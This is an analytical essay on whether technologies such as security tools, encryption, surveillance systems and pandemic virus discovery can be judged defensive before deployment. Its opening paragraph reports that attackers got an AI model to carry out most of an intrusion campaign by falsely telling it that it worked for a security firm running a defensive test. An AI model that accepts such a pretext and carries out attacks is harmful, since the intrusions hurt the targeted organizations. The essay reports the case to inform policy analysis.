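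In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a group it linked to the Chinese government had used its AI model, Claude, to try to break into about 30 organizations and had succeeded in a few cases. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80 to 90% of the work, largely with ordinary open-source testing tools. The attackers had told Claude that it worked for a security firm and was running a defensive test. The story was plausible because a real tester would have made many of the same requests.

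The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that evidence of AI use in real cyberattacks had grown over the previous year. Much of it comes from AI companies, which can see what their customers do but not what those customers would have done without AI. It is good evidence that misuse happens, but it doesn't reliably show whether AI has helped attackers more than defenders.

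Lohn (2025), in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, doubts that this broader question has a single answer. Lohn collected nine arguments that attackers have the advantage in cyber conflict and nine that defenders do, and identified 44 ways AI may change the balance between them. For example, AI may speed up the discovery of flaws and lead to more complex products that need defending, but it may also help engineers design products with fewer flaws.

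One of Lohn's 18 arguments is that attackers need only one success, while another is that they must get through every defense. Both can be true, depending on how an organization arranges its defenses. Suppose each of three defenses stops 90% of attempts. If they are placed one behind another, an intruder gets through all three 0.1% of the time. If they protect three separate entrances to the same network, an intruder who tries all three gets through at least one 27% of the time. A tool that weakens one defense is far more dangerous in the second arrangement.

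Measuring costs would not settle whether these tools are defensive either. Lohn reports that published estimates of what offensive cyber operations cost differ by a factor of about a million. With estimates that far apart, the cost ratio that Glaser and Kaufmann proposed for armies is not much use.

### Which tools can be classified early

A single kind of tool is easier to classify than AI or cybersecurity as a whole. A tool is more likely to be defensive if its output is of little use to people who don't control the target system. Repairing a computer, for example, mostly benefits its owner, but a working method of breaking in is useful to anyone who has it. An assessor can usually tell from a tool's design, before deployment, which kind of output it will produce.

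Ranked from the easiest to call defensive to the hardest, the main types are:

| Type of tool | Early classification | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Memory-safe programming languages | Defensive, with high confidence | Attackers can write their own programs in them |
| Automatic patching | Defensive, with fairly high confidence | An attacker who controls the update system reaches every user |
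| Flaw finders that developers use before release | Probably defensive | Someone else runs the same tool after release |
| Flaw finders for software already in use | Depends on p, and on how fast users install repairs | Attackers find flaws, or study repairs, before users update |
| Penetration-testing tools | Depends on the user | Criminals copy them |
| Exploit generators | Offensive unless access is tightly limited | The output is already a method of attack |

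Memory-safe languages prevent common programming mistakes that let an outsider read or change parts of a computer's memory. Because the languages prevent these flaws, defenders don't have to find them before attackers do. Google began writing new Android code in such languages, and the share of Android's vulnerabilities that came from memory mistakes fell from 76% in 2019 to 24% in 2024. An assessor could have predicted from the languages' design that this share would fall, but not by how much. The main obstacle to wider use is the cost of rewriting old code.

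Automatic patching raises q, which helps at every value of p, and it especially protects organizations that would otherwise patch slowly. It ranks slightly lower because it gives one supplier a way into every customer's computers. In 2020, attackers identified by the American government as Russian intelligence hid malicious code in an update from the software company SolarWinds, and about 18,000 customers installed it. The risk is serious, but engineers know about it in advance and can reduce it, for instance by checking updates independently and releasing them in stages.

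Tools that find software flaws are harder to classify because their effect depends heavily on when they are used. A developer who searches private code before release has a head start that no attacker can match, and some AI companies try to create a similar head start by giving defenders new models first. After release, both sides can search the same program. A funder could still make these tools more likely to help defenders by paying for repairs and installation along with the search, since discoveries may leave users worse off if the flaws aren't repaired or the users are slow to install the repairs.

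Exploit generators, which turn a known flaw into a working attack, are the hardest cybersecurity tools to justify calling defensive. A working attack can convince developers who ignored a warning that the flaw is dangerous, and testers can use it to check that a repair works. For both of these defensive uses, only the developer or the system's owner needs to see the attack. If anyone can run the generator, it also helps attackers exploit any computer that still has the flaw, including those whose owners don't know about it.

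## Which is the defensive technology, encryption or surveillance?

Encryption scrambles information so that only someone with the right key can read it, while surveillance collects information about people with or without their consent. Supporters present each as a defense against the other, so an assessor can't classify either one without first deciding who the attacker is. A police wiretap protects people from a kidnapper who plans by text message, and encryption hinders it. But when a secret police force is hunting dissidents, encryption protects them from the wiretap, and they may be using the same app as the kidnapper.

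### When encryption was a munition

For most of the Cold War, the main users of strong encryption were armies, diplomats and spies. The United States put it on the Munitions List, which restricts weapons exports, partly so that American intelligence agencies could keep reading foreign messages. By the early 1990s banks and software companies wanted encryption too, but export permission was easy to get only if the keys were short, usually 40 bits.

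A 40-bit key has 2⁴⁰, or about 1.1 trillion, possible values. In 1995 the French researcher Damien Doligez found one by trial and error in eight days, using about 120 workstations and a few larger computers. People in the United States could use 128-bit keys, which would have taken the same machines 2⁸⁸ times as long to find.

The American programmer Phil Zimmermann had already made the limit hard to enforce. In 1991 he released PGP (Pretty Good Privacy), a free program that gave anyone with a home computer strong encryption for email and files. Copies soon reached other countries over the internet, and in 1993 federal investigators began looking into whether he had exported a munition without a license. In 1995 MIT Press published the program's source code as a book, because the controls did not cover printed books. Prosecutors dropped the case in January 1996 without bringing charges.

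A few months later, a committee of the National Research Council made what may be the best early classification of encryption. Thirteen of its sixteen members had security clearances and heard classified briefings, so they knew the government's secret reasons for wanting controls. The committee still concluded that wider use of encryption would do more good than harm, even though it would make some investigations harder. Nobody has managed to count the crimes that encryption prevented or the investigations it ruined, so later events have not strictly confirmed the judgment. But the committee was right that ordinary commerce would come to depend on encryption, which now protects nearly all web traffic.

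The government moved most commercial encryption off the Munitions List at the end of 1996, and in January 2000 it let companies export ordinary consumer products with keys of any length to most countries. But many browsers and websites still supported the weak export-grade encryption in 2015, when researchers found that an attacker could trick them into using it. Breaking it by then took a few hours and about $100 of rented computing. The export rules were meant to keep foreigners' messages readable, but they had left Americans exposed too.

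### Encryption in criminal hands

Encryption can also be a weapon, since ransomware uses it to lock victims' files. Adam Young and Moti Yung described a practical version of this attack in 1996, long before it became a large criminal business, and built a prototype. Their method used public-key encryption, in which one key locks data and a different one unlocks it. The malicious program carries only the locking key, so a victim who takes the program apart still can't recover the files. Victims paid more than $1 billion in ransoms in 2023.

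Criminals do great harm with encryption, but that is a weak argument for keeping it from the public. A ransomware gang needs only one working copy of a method that textbooks have printed for decades, while defenders need encryption in every bank, hospital and phone. Law-abiding companies would obey restrictions and criminals would ignore them, so restrictions would hurt defenders more than attackers.

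Criminal phone networks are a harder case because the secrecy itself causes the harm. EncroChat sold modified phones to about 60,000 users, many of them drug traffickers. French and Dutch police broke into the network in 2020 and read messages for about two months. By mid-2023, Europol had counted 6,558 arrests. The FBI secretly ran its own encrypted phone company, Anom, which distributed about 12,000 devices.

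Both operations gave police the messages without weakening anyone else's encryption. They worked because many criminals used the same specialist networks, and similar operations would help much less against one offender using a popular free app. An assessor could have learned more from how EncroChat was sold than from how its encryption worked. EncroChat's dealers charged around €1,500 for six months of service when free apps already offered strong encryption, and few people without something serious to hide would have paid that.

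### A way in for the police

Most democratic governments no longer try to keep encryption from the public. Instead, they ask for a way to read particular messages with a warrant. If only the police could ever use that access, encryption would still protect people from criminals without shielding those criminals from the courts, so the argument is mostly about whether anyone else could use it.

Telephone networks have the longest record, because a 1994 American law requires phone companies to build in the ability to wiretap. In 2004 and 2005, unknown intruders used similar wiretapping functions at Vodafone Greece to tap about 100 phones, including the prime minister's. In 2024, American officials disclosed that hackers linked to the Chinese government had broken into several US phone companies and copied data, including information that police had requested under court orders. That December,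 the American cybersecurity agency CISA advised senior officials and politicians to use only end-to-end encrypted messaging, which even the company carrying the messages can't read. An FBI official also recommended encryption to the public, although the bureau still wanted companies to be able to answer warrants.

The hackers would have reached many call records even if the network had no built-in wiretapping, so the episode does not show how much danger the 1994 law added. But the Greek case had already given assessors good reason to expect intruders to target wiretapping systems.

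Britain's dispute with Apple is about the same risk. Apple's Advanced Data Protection keeps the keys to cloud backups on users' own devices, so Apple can't open the backups even when a court orders it to. The British government served Apple with a technical capability notice, a secret order to keep the ability to open users' backups, and in February 2025 Apple withdrew the feature for British users. The government refused for almost two years to confirm that the notice existed. *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice* (Martin, 2026) reported that a tribunal confirmed it in November 2026, and that a hearing on whether the notice is lawful should follow in the first half of 2027.

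Even governments have had trouble keeping track of the demand. The tribunal's judges, Carmichael, Chamberlain and Johnson (2026), write that the US director of national intelligence announced in August 2025 that Britain had agreed to drop it. Weeks later, the Financial Times reported that Britain had issued a new order in September.

A British government spokesperson argued that a judge can already authorize a search of a criminal's home, parcel or car, and that the online world is no different. This is a reasonable view of what courts should be able to permit. The comparison is weaker technically, because a provider that must be able to decrypt any suspect's messages has to keep a way to decrypt every user's, whereas a warrant to search one house does not require locksmiths to keep a copy of every customer's key.

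The European Union is debating a proposed law against child sexual abuse that opponents call Chat Control. According to *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning* (2026), interim rules let companies scan unencrypted messages until April 2028, and by June 2026 negotiators had provisionally left encrypted messages out of the permanent law. But in December, *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung* (Reuter, 2026) reported that the Irish presidency of the EU Council had proposed dropping the explicit protection for encrypted messages. The German Bar Association warned that this could allow client-side scanning, in which the phone checks a message before encrypting it. Negotiators hoped to finish on December 8.

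Client-side scanning leaves the encryption working as designed, so an assessor who examined only the encryption would find nothing wrong. Supporters and critics disagree about how safe it is. *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning* cites the Internet Watch Foundation, a child-protection charity, which considers matching known abuse images effective and protective of privacy. It also cites a group of security researchers who in 2021 compared client-side scanning to bulk interception on every device.

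The accuracy of scanning on phones depends on whether the program looks for new images of abuse or known ones. Suppose people send a billion images a day, and one in a million shows abuse and is not yet in any database. A program that classifies 99.9% of images correctly would catch about 999 of the 1,000 abusive images but also flag about a million innocent ones, so only about one flag in a thousand would be right. Matching against a list of known images produces far fewer false alarms, but the matching program would work just as well if the list included political images, and the phone's owner cannot check what is on the list.

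The European Parliament's negotiators wanted to limit searches to particular suspects and require a judge's approval, according to *EU-Rat will für mehr Überwachung offenbar tricksen* (Rudl, 2026). Their proposal would protect people by restricting who can be searched, which leaves open whether the technology itself is defensive. The European Commission (2025) promised a roadmap to technologies that would give police lawful access to encrypted data while safeguarding cybersecurity. The digital-rights group EFF replied that no such access to end-to-end encrypted messages exists.

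Nobody has proved that it is impossible to give authorities safe access to encrypted communications, but attempts to find a way have gone badly for more than thirty years. In 1993 the American government proposed the Clipper chip, which encrypted phone calls and kept a spare key for the authorities. A year later the researcher Matt Blaze showed how users could keep the encryption while disabling the spare key. An assessor should assume that a new access scheme will also let in people its designers meant to keep out, unless there is strong evidence that it won't.

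### Encryption against quantum computers

Quantum-resistant encryption, Sandberg's example, is probably the best case for classifying a technology in advance. The mathematician Peter Shor identified the threat in 1994, when nobody could build a large quantum computer, so defenders had decades to prepare. The American standards agency, NIST, invited researchers to submit replacements in 2016 and published the first finished standards in 2024.

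New encryption has to be in place well before quantum computers can break the old kind, because a spy can store encrypted messages now and read them later. The mathematician Michele Mosca expressed this as an inequality. Let x be the number of years a message must stay secret, y the number of years it takes to replace the old encryption, and z the number of years until someone can break it. If x + y is greater than z, some messages will become readable too soon. Suppose messages must stay secret for 10 years, replacement takes 5, and a capable machine is 12 years away. If replacement begins today, messages sent under the old encryption between years 2 and 5 will still become readable before their 10 years are up.

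The National Security Agency warned in December 2026 that adversaries are already collecting encrypted information to decrypt later (quoted in *Feds*, Matishak and Martin, 2026). A presidential order from June 2026 requires the most important systems to adopt post-quantum methods for exchanging keys by 2030 and for digital signatures by 2031, and gives government agencies until 2035 to finish.

It was easier to tell what the new encryption was for than whether any one version would work. In 2022 researchers broke SIKE, a candidate that had survived several rounds of NIST's review, in about an hour on a single processor core. In November 2026 Anthropic used unreleased AI models to find a theoretical quantum attack on structured lattices, the mathematics behind two of the new standards. *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention* (Otto, 2026) says the result weakens that mathematics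 only slightly and does not endanger data now. The NSA still advises using the lattice standards. A sensible funder would still support methods that rest on different mathematics, as NIST has done.

AI may also have shortened the time available. On December 2, 2026, American agencies announced that AI companies had privately disclosed discoveries affecting some encryption now in use. The agencies said these discoveries posed no immediate and widespread threat, and did not name the affected systems. The headline of Tangermann (2026), *NSA Says AI Labs Have Broken Major Encryption Protocols*, therefore goes further than the announcement.

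Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, cites a Reuters report that the NSA has already made AI companies stop their research on cryptography and has proposed rules for future work. Soghoian considers such a ban unwise and expects it to fail. The ban resembles the old controls on PGP, since the government is again trying to restrict mathematics that anyone with a computer might reproduce. But the case for delay is stronger than it was for PGP, because PGP gave people a way to protect their messages, whereas a newly found weakness helps attackers at once and helps defenders only after they have replaced the cryptography it breaks.

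### Bostrom's case for monitoring everyone

*The vulnerable world hypothesis* (Bostrom, 2019) makes the most ambitious argument for surveillance as a defense. It considers a technology that would make it easy for a small group to cause mass destruction. Bostrom argues that if such a technology is possible and people keep inventing things, they will eventually discover it, and civilization will almost certainly be devastated unless governments become far better at preventing crimes and at cooperating with one another. Police today catch many criminals, but they can't make it nearly impossible for anyone to commit a particular crime.

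Ordinary policing would not be enough because there are so many possible attackers. Suppose one person in a million would destroy a city if it were easy. In a world of 8 billion people, that is 8,000 attackers. If police stopped 99% of them, the remaining 80 would still destroy 80 cities. Police would have to stop about 99.99% for the expected number of destroyed cities to fall below one.

"The Vulnerable World Hypothesis" by Nick Bostrom describes how mass surveillance might work, with everyone wearing a "freedom tag" with cameras and microphones while computers interpret the recordings as they arrive. Bostrom told the Oxford student newspaper Cherwell that the paper "doesn't exactly argue for mass surveillance." He argues that the ability to monitor everyone would protect against many dangers, including some that nobody has thought of, and that the strength of this reason for developing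 it depends on how likely such a danger is to exist. A reply to the forum post *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world*, which criticizes the idea, points out that Bostrom also discusses the drawbacks of surveillance.

Buterin quotes the freedom tag to illustrate his warning about central control. One of his examples of a central authority that did harm is the World Health Organization, which was slow to acknowledge that Covid spreads through the air. That example is more about bad judgment than tyranny, but a government that could see and hear everyone could impose its mistakes very thoroughly.

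Total harm depends on both risks. If monitoring removed a 10% chance of catastrophe but added a 5% chance of permanent tyranny, it would be worth having only if the tyranny were less than twice as bad as the catastrophe. Nobody knows the real probabilities or how bad each outcome would be. But the timing favors Buterin's position, because a government building toward Bostrom's system would gain most of the power to oppress long before it could provide the protection. In the example, a system that catches 99% of would-be attackers still leaves 80 cities in ruins, but it could already find nearly every organizer of a protest.

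### How surveillance acquires new uses

The more common danger is function creep, the gradual use of a system for purposes other than the one people accepted it for. Collecting the information is usually the expensive part. Once a database exists, searching it for another purpose costs almost nothing, and the new purpose is often a good one, such as solving a murder or finding a missing child. The officials who promised to limit the system may also have left their jobs. If there is a 5% chance each year that someone will successfully argue for a new use, the chance of at least one new use within ten years is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%.

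Singapore's TraceTogether followed this course in under a year. The government launched the app in March 2020. It used Bluetooth to record which phones had been near one another, so that health officials could warn people exposed to Covid. Officials promised to use the data only for contact tracing. In January 2021, when almost 80% of residents had joined, a minister told parliament that police could demand the data for criminal investigations under an existing law. Police had already done so once, in a murder case. The minister responsible for the app admitted not having thought of that law when making the promise. The disclosure angered the public, and parliament then limited police access to seven categories of serious crime.

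Nothing suggests that the original promise was dishonest, which makes the case more troubling for an assessor who relies on intentions. A lawyer who read the criminal procedure code in March 2020 could have predicted the result better than a minister who knew the app's purpose.

Pegasus, a program from the Israeli company NSO Group, lets governments take over a phone and read its messages after the phone has decrypted them. NSO says it sells Pegasus only to vetted government agencies, for use against terrorism and serious crime, and Israel's defense ministry must license exports. Mexico bought Pegasus during a war with drug cartels. In 2017 the Canadian research group Citizen Lab found that someone had used it there against scientists and campaigners who wanted a tax on soft drinks.

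Poland's anti-corruption agency bought Pegasus with money from a fund for crime victims. The next government reported in 2024 that Polish agencies had used it on 578 people, and the known targets include the senator who ran the main opposition party's 2019 election campaign. "Function creep" may be too mild a term for such cases, since some customers may have intended political spying from the start. Pegasus has helped police catch dangerous criminals, but neither NSO's contracts nor Israel's licenses reliably restricted its use to such targets.

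License-plate readers began as a way to find stolen cars. The American company Flock Safety connects cameras in thousands of communities, so an officer in one town can search for a car in many others. In May 2025 a sheriff's office in Texas searched more than 83,000 cameras for a woman who had had an abortion. The sheriff said her family feared for her safety, but records that emerged later showed that officers had also opened an investigation into the death of the fetus. The same year, journalists found that local police had run thousands of searches connected to immigration enforcement, and an audit in Illinois found that Flock had violated state law by giving federal border agents access to Illinois data.

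Flock responded by pausing its trial programs with federal agencies. In February 2026, Mountain View, California, switched off its cameras after learning that federal agencies had searched its data through a setting the city said it had never approved. Mountain View had rules against such sharing, but enforcing them depended on someone noticing the setting was on.

### Promises and designs

All three systems relied largely on promises, contracts or laws. A designer can instead try to build a system that cannot do certain things. Contact tracing is an unusually good case for comparison, because several designs with nearly the same purpose appeared within months of one another.

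In TraceTogether, each phone kept its list of encounters for 25 days, and the data reached a central database only if the user uploaded it. But the health ministry held the key that could turn the list into names. In the system that Apple and Google released in May 2020, phones exchanged random codes. Users who tested positive could publish their phone's codes, and every other phone checked privately whether it had received any of them. The authorities never received a list of contacts, so police had none to demand. But this also meant that health officials couldn't use the system to see who had infected whom.

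Germany used both approaches. Its official Covid app used the Apple and Google system. Many restaurants used a private app, Luca, which recorded visitors' contact details and encrypted them twice, so that neither the restaurant nor the health office could read them without the other. In late 2021, police in Mainz were looking for witnesses to a fatal fall outside a restaurant. At their request, the health office pretended there had been an infection and obtained the details of 21 visitors, although German law prohibited using the data this way. Luca's encryption worked, but its designers had given a key to the health office, which was willing to help the police.

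In April 2020, months before the Singapore disclosure, about 300 scientists warned that contact-tracing systems able to reveal who had met whom could later be put to other uses. They based the warning on published designs, so this is a fairly strong case of classification in advance. They could not have predicted which country or crime would be involved, but an assessor would not have needed to know either to choose between designs.

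Deleting surveillance records also helps if it happens soon enough. Suppose a city's cameras read 500,000 plates a day. If the city keeps every record for Flock's usual 30 days, police can search 15 million of them and follow a car's movements for a month. New Hampshire requires police to delete most records within three minutes, which would leave about 1,000 at any moment. The cameras could still spot a stolen car as it passed, but nobody could look up where a given driver had been last week.

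An assessor could have compared these systems from their designs and rules before anyone switched them on:

| System | Main limit | Could police use it for a new purpose? |
|---|---|---|
| Pegasus | Contract and export license | Yes, on any phone the customer can infect |
| TraceTogether | Promise, and storage on the phone | Yes, by ordering a user to hand over the data |
| Luca | Two keys, held by different parties | Yes, if the health office helps |
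| Plate readers with 30-day storage | Automatic deletion | Yes, for the past month's movements |
| Plate readers with three-minute storage | Almost immediate deletion | Only for cars already on a watch list |
| Apple and Google's system | No central list of contacts | Not to find out who met whom |

Buterin hopes to go further with cryptography. A zero-knowledge proof lets someone prove a statement, such as that they are over 18, without revealing anything else. Differential privacy adds random noise to published totals so they reveal very little about any individual. Buterin imagines thousands of people sharing readings from pocket air testers during an epidemic, with mathematical protection against other uses of the data. Testing a neighborhood's wastewater for disease provides some of the same protection without cryptography, because everyone's samples are mixed together.

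These guarantees begin only once the data is in the protected system. A camera captures every face in front of it, so its owner must trust the software that decides what to keep, and whoever controls the updates can change that software. A legislature can also extend a three-minute limit to thirty days. Apple's backups had about as strong a limit as a company can offer, and the British government still got the feature withdrawn. But Apple did not hold the keys, so it couldn't quietly hand over the backups. It had to withdraw the feature, and its customers noticed. A design limit is therefore better evidence than a promise, but only while people can inspect the system and learn when someone changes it.

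Such limits are much harder to apply to Bostrom's freedom tags. A license plate reader can do its job with a short list of stolen cars, but the tags are meant to stop dangers that nobody has imagined yet. They can't work from a fixed list, so someone must keep the power to add to it.

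## Is disease surveillance defensive?

Some kinds of disease surveillance are about as clearly defensive as any technology, but others may help attackers more than defenders. Funders use the same label for at least four activities: clinics reporting patients who have certain illnesses, laboratories testing sewage for genetic traces of pathogens, field teams collecting unknown viruses from wild animals, and laboratory researchers trying to work out which of those viruses could cause a pandemic.

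Clinic reports and sewage tests find diseases that people already have. Collecting and ranking viruses can identify dangerous ones that may never infect anyone, and the results can include a virus that an attacker would not otherwise have known about.

| Activity | What it finds | When it can help | What an attacker could learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinic reporting | Illness in people who see a doctor | After patients fall ill | Almost nothing |
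| Wastewater sequencing | Pathogens that infected people shed | Sometimes before doctors notice | Very little, because the pathogen is already spreading |
| Collecting animal viruses | Viruses that may never infect anyone | Years before an outbreak, if one ever comes | Many genomes, mostly of harmless viruses |
| Ranking viruses in the laboratory | The few that could cause a pandemic | Years before an outbreak | Which genomes are dangerous |

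### Waiting for patients

Clinic reporting is cheap because doctors are examining the patients anyway, and a good doctor can notice a new disease without any test for it. The first official report of AIDS was an American government bulletin in June 1981 that described five young men in Los Angeles with a rare form of pneumonia. But HIV takes years to make people ill, and later genetic studies suggest it had been spreading in the United States for about a decade by then.

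Disease surveillance reports contain private information about patients, but almost nothing useful to an attacker. They can still harm whoever makes them. When South Africa announced the Omicron variant of Covid in November 2021, many countries banned flights from southern Africa within days, which gave other governments a reason to withhold similar findings.

*Strategies to Improve Detection of Novel Pandemic Pathogens* (Demarsh, Nascimento de Lima and colleagues, 2026) compared three ways to find a new disease in a simulated military population. Environmental sampling detected a virus like the original Covid strain first, wearable sensors second, and a system that waits for symptoms last. The advantage over waiting for symptoms shrank when the disease spread very easily, when most infected people felt ill, or when people became infectious soon after catching it.

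### What wastewater tests have found

Most wastewater programs look for a short list of known pathogens. *Measles RNA detection in wastewater solids* (2026) covers six months of measles testing at 147 American treatment plants, where 63 of 11,598 samples were positive. The odds of a clinical case were about 16 times as high in the seven days after a positive sample as after a negative one. In one New Mexico county, according to CIDRAP's *Look to the sewers* (2026), the first of 14 cases appeared 12 days after a positive sample. Another county had a positive sample but no cases, perhaps because someone infectious was passing through.

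Pray, Roguet and colleagues report in *Genotype-Specific Detection of Measles Virus Using Wastewater Surveillance* that Wisconsin's targeted test detected a single infected person among about 30,000 residents in February 2026. The laboratory had the result three days after the plant collected the sample, but only a few hours before a clinic's report of the same case reached the state.

The same test missed the second patient in all eight samples taken while that person was at home and infectious. The virus had a mutation in the part of the genome that the test targets. Fewer than 2% of the available sequences of that measles type had the mutation when the developers designed the test, but 75% of those from the following months did. A clinic had already found this patient when the developers released a corrected version on March 2.

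Pray and colleagues did find the second patient's virus when they re-examined the wastewater with untargeted sequencing, which reads all the genetic material in a sample. In principle, this method can also detect a pathogen nobody has seen before. If an unfamiliar sequence appears 3 times one week, then 6, 12 and 24 times in the following weeks, something is probably spreading, even if no one can identify it.

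The largest American network of this kind is CASPER. *Deep untargeted wastewater metagenomic sequencing from sewersheds across the United States* (Justen, Rushford and colleagues, 2026) reports on 1,206 samples from 27 sites that serve 13 million people. The sequencing results followed the known trends for Covid, influenza and another common respiratory virus. SecureBio Detection (2026), a nonprofit group in the network, says that CASPER once found a single measles case in an area of more than a million people and had detected measles 21 times by March 2026. The group doesn't know how many cases the network missed, so nobody can calculate a detection rate from these detections. Measles is also an imperfect stand-in for a new virus, because researchers already know its genome.

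### What early warning costs

Human viruses make up only about one in 10,000 of the sequences in CASPER's data, and most of the rest come from bacteria. Finding a rare virus therefore takes a great deal of sequencing. Grimm, Kaufman and colleagues, in *Inferring the sensitivity of wastewater metagenomic sequencing for early detection of viruses*, used three older sets of samples to estimate the yearly cost at one site:

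| Type of virus | Detection before 1% of people have caught it | Detection before 0.01% have caught it |
|---|---|---|
| Like norovirus, a stomach virus | $52,200 to $141,000 | $141,000 to $5.9 million |
| Like the Covid virus | $144,000 to $11.8 million | $2 million to over $1 billion |

The ranges are wide because sewers and laboratory procedures differ. Concentrating chosen viruses before sequencing cut the cost of finding the Covid virus at 0.01% to between $69,100 and $287,000 in two of the three sets. This method helps only with viruses chosen in advance, so it is less able to find a new one.

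Testing airplane wastewater may be a cheaper way to detect emerging viruses than testing city sewage. McLaren (2026), in *Metagenomic sequencing of composite airplane wastewater for surveillance of emerging viruses*, found that human viruses were typically about 13 times as abundant in pooled airplane waste from Boston's airport as in the city's sewage. If one person in 1,000 had Covid, that would cut the sequencing cost of detecting it from about $1,000 to $75 per sample. The comparison covers four days at one airport. An airport sample also includes waste from far fewer people than a city's sewage does, so it may miss a rare infection.

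If infections with a new virus double every three days in a city of a million, they take about 20 days to grow from 100 (0.01% of the population) to 10,000 (1%). A system that can detect the virus at 0.01% therefore gains almost three weeks over one that needs 1%. But CASPER's fastest result as of March 2026 took seven days from sample to warning, and in that time 100 infections would become about 500.

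From 2020 to 2025 the US government spent about $360 million a year on genomic surveillance, most of it on wastewater. *U.S. Genomic Surveillance* (Adalja, Cicero and colleagues, 2026) reports that this money paid for about 1,500 sites covering 45% of the population, or a little over $2 a year per person covered. Funding fell to $155 million in 2026, and the president requested $70 million for 2027. IFP, a Washington think tank, has proposed spending up to $100 million a year on untargeted sequencing alone.

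A warning also has to reach someone who can act on it. Adalja and colleagues found that some programs have no connection to local health officials, and that some airport results don't routinely reach the nearest city. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2026) cautions that without people and plans for responding, the technology could become "an expensive data generator." That would waste money without giving an attacker any new ability.

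Wastewater sequencing creates little hazardous knowledge. The genome of a virus already spreading among people is of little extra use to an attacker, but health officials can use it to design tests and vaccines. An assessor could have predicted this from the design, since the method finds only what is already in the sewer.

### Human DNA in the samples

Untargeted sequencing also reads human DNA, and the better samples contain more of it. McLaren found that human sequences, like human viruses, were more abundant in the airplane waste. In 2023 a University of Florida team that studies sea turtles reported recovering human DNA from rivers, beach sand and indoor air. Some of the DNA was good enough to reveal a person's sex and likely ancestry.

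Mixing many people's waste protects their privacy only if the group is large. One resident of a city of a million supplies roughly a millionth of the human material in its wastewater, but a passenger on a plane with 200 people supplies about a two-hundredth. In August 2020 the University of Arizona found the Covid virus in the wastewater of a single dormitory, tested the residents, and identified two infected students who had no symptoms. The students probably benefited, but another institution could use the same steps to find someone against their wishes.

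Adalja and colleagues also worry about harm to whole communities. Wastewater testing can indicate how common HIV, sexually transmitted infections or drug use are in a neighborhood, though none of its residents agreed to the test. Function creep usually happens this way, and it will get easier. Sandberg observes that, because the cost of reading DNA is falling, we can foresee that people will hardly be able to keep their genomes private.

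Laboratories can reduce the danger by sampling large populations and deleting human sequences before they store the data. An outsider can check both design choices before the program starts. With those limits, wastewater sequencing is probably the strongest case in this field for classifying a technology as defensive before it is deployed.

### The search for unknown viruses

Virus discovery is based on the reasonable idea that many new human diseases come from animals. The US Agency for International Development (USAID), the main American foreign-aid agency until 2025, ran a roughly $200 million program called PREDICT for about ten years from 2009. It aimed to build a global early-warning system for diseases that move between wildlife and people. Field teams sampled bats, rodents, monkeys and other animals in places where people often have contact with them.

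The American Veterinary Medical Association (AVMA, 2020) reported that PREDICT had identified 1,100 unique viruses, aided 60 laboratories and trained 6,200 people in 30 countries. The project also produced a public tool for ranking newly discovered animal viruses by their risk of spreading to people.

The successor, DEEP VZN, was meant to be larger. USAID's *Discovery & Exploration of Emerging Pathogens* (2021), the call for applications, offered up to $125 million over five years to find unknown viruses and assess whether they could cause epidemics or pandemics. It required the winner to share the data publicly so that others could use them to develop tests, medicines and vaccines. Washington State University, which won the award, expected to find 8,000 to 12,000 new viruses.

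USAID cited an estimate that mammals and birds carry 1.67 million undiscovered viruses, of which 631,000 to 827,000 could infect people. By that estimate, PREDICT had found about one virus for every 1,500 still undiscovered, and even DEEP VZN would have found fewer than one in a hundred of them if it had met its goal.

A virus's genome alone does not show whether it could cause a pandemic, so researchers also study the most worrying viruses in the laboratory. USAID called this work lengthy and expensive. Sandberg argues that the dangers of gain-of-function research, which can make a pathogen spread more easily, are easy to foresee because they follow from the research's defining feature. Ranking viruses by how dangerous they are need not involve changing them, but its purpose is to identify the dangerous ones, so an assessor can foresee the risk in much the same way. This is one reason governments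 review some of this research before funding it.

### Would a ranked list help attackers or vaccine makers?

The best-known critic of DEEP VZN was the MIT biologist Kevin Esvelt. *The pandemic threat of DEEP VZN*, a forum post about an interview with him, summarizes his argument that publishing the genomes of viruses that could cause pandemics would give attackers blueprints. He estimated that tens of thousands of people already had the skill to build a virus from its genome. Esvelt does not oppose disease surveillance in general. SecureBio Detection, the wastewater group, began as a project in his laboratory, so he has both relevant knowledge and a stake in where the money goes.

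Ranking viruses by pandemic risk matters more for misuse than collecting them. Suppose field teams publish 10,000 viral genomes, ten of them from viruses that could cause a pandemic. Someone who picks a genome at random has a one-in-a-thousand chance of getting a dangerous virus. If laboratories then publish the names of the ten, that person no longer has to guess.

Defenders of the program reply that a vaccine maker faces the same obstacle, since no company can prepare for hundreds of thousands of viruses. Covid showed how much harm a new disease does while people wait for tests and vaccines. Some research from before 2020 did help. Scientists had shown that the drug remdesivir worked in the laboratory against bat coronaviruses, and doctors later used it to treat Covid, though its benefit was modest.

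The answer depends mostly on whether anyone would act on the list before an outbreak. A vaccine against a virus that infects nobody has no customers, and researchers can't run an ordinary trial to see whether it prevents the disease. Earlier research on SARS and MERS, two related viruses that had already infected people, helped companies design the Covid vaccines quickly. Vaccine makers can therefore prepare for a whole family of viruses by studying its known members. This seems the better argument for most families, though it would fail for a virus unlike any known one.

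By a rough calculation, even a very small risk of misuse per person would match the natural risk from the viruses DEEP VZN finds. Suppose nature causes a pandemic every 50 years, DEEP VZN finds 12,000 of the 1.67 million viruses, and each virus is equally likely to cause the next pandemic. The chance that one of those 12,000 causes a natural pandemic in any given year is then about one in 7,000. If 30,000 people could build one of these viruses, a deliberate pandemic would be just as likely with each person having a one-in-200-million chance per year of causing one.

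Field teams would choose places where viruses often reach people, so their list might be far more likely than a random sample to include the next pandemic virus. If it were 20 times as likely, the threshold would rise to about one in 10 million. Nobody knows whether the true risk per person is above or below that. The calculation also favors the program by assuming that a listed virus would have a working vaccine in time.

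The number of people with the skills to misuse a published genome could also grow. Bengio and colleagues report that several AI companies added safeguards to models they released in 2025 because testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. A genome published today would still be available if those skills became common in ten years.

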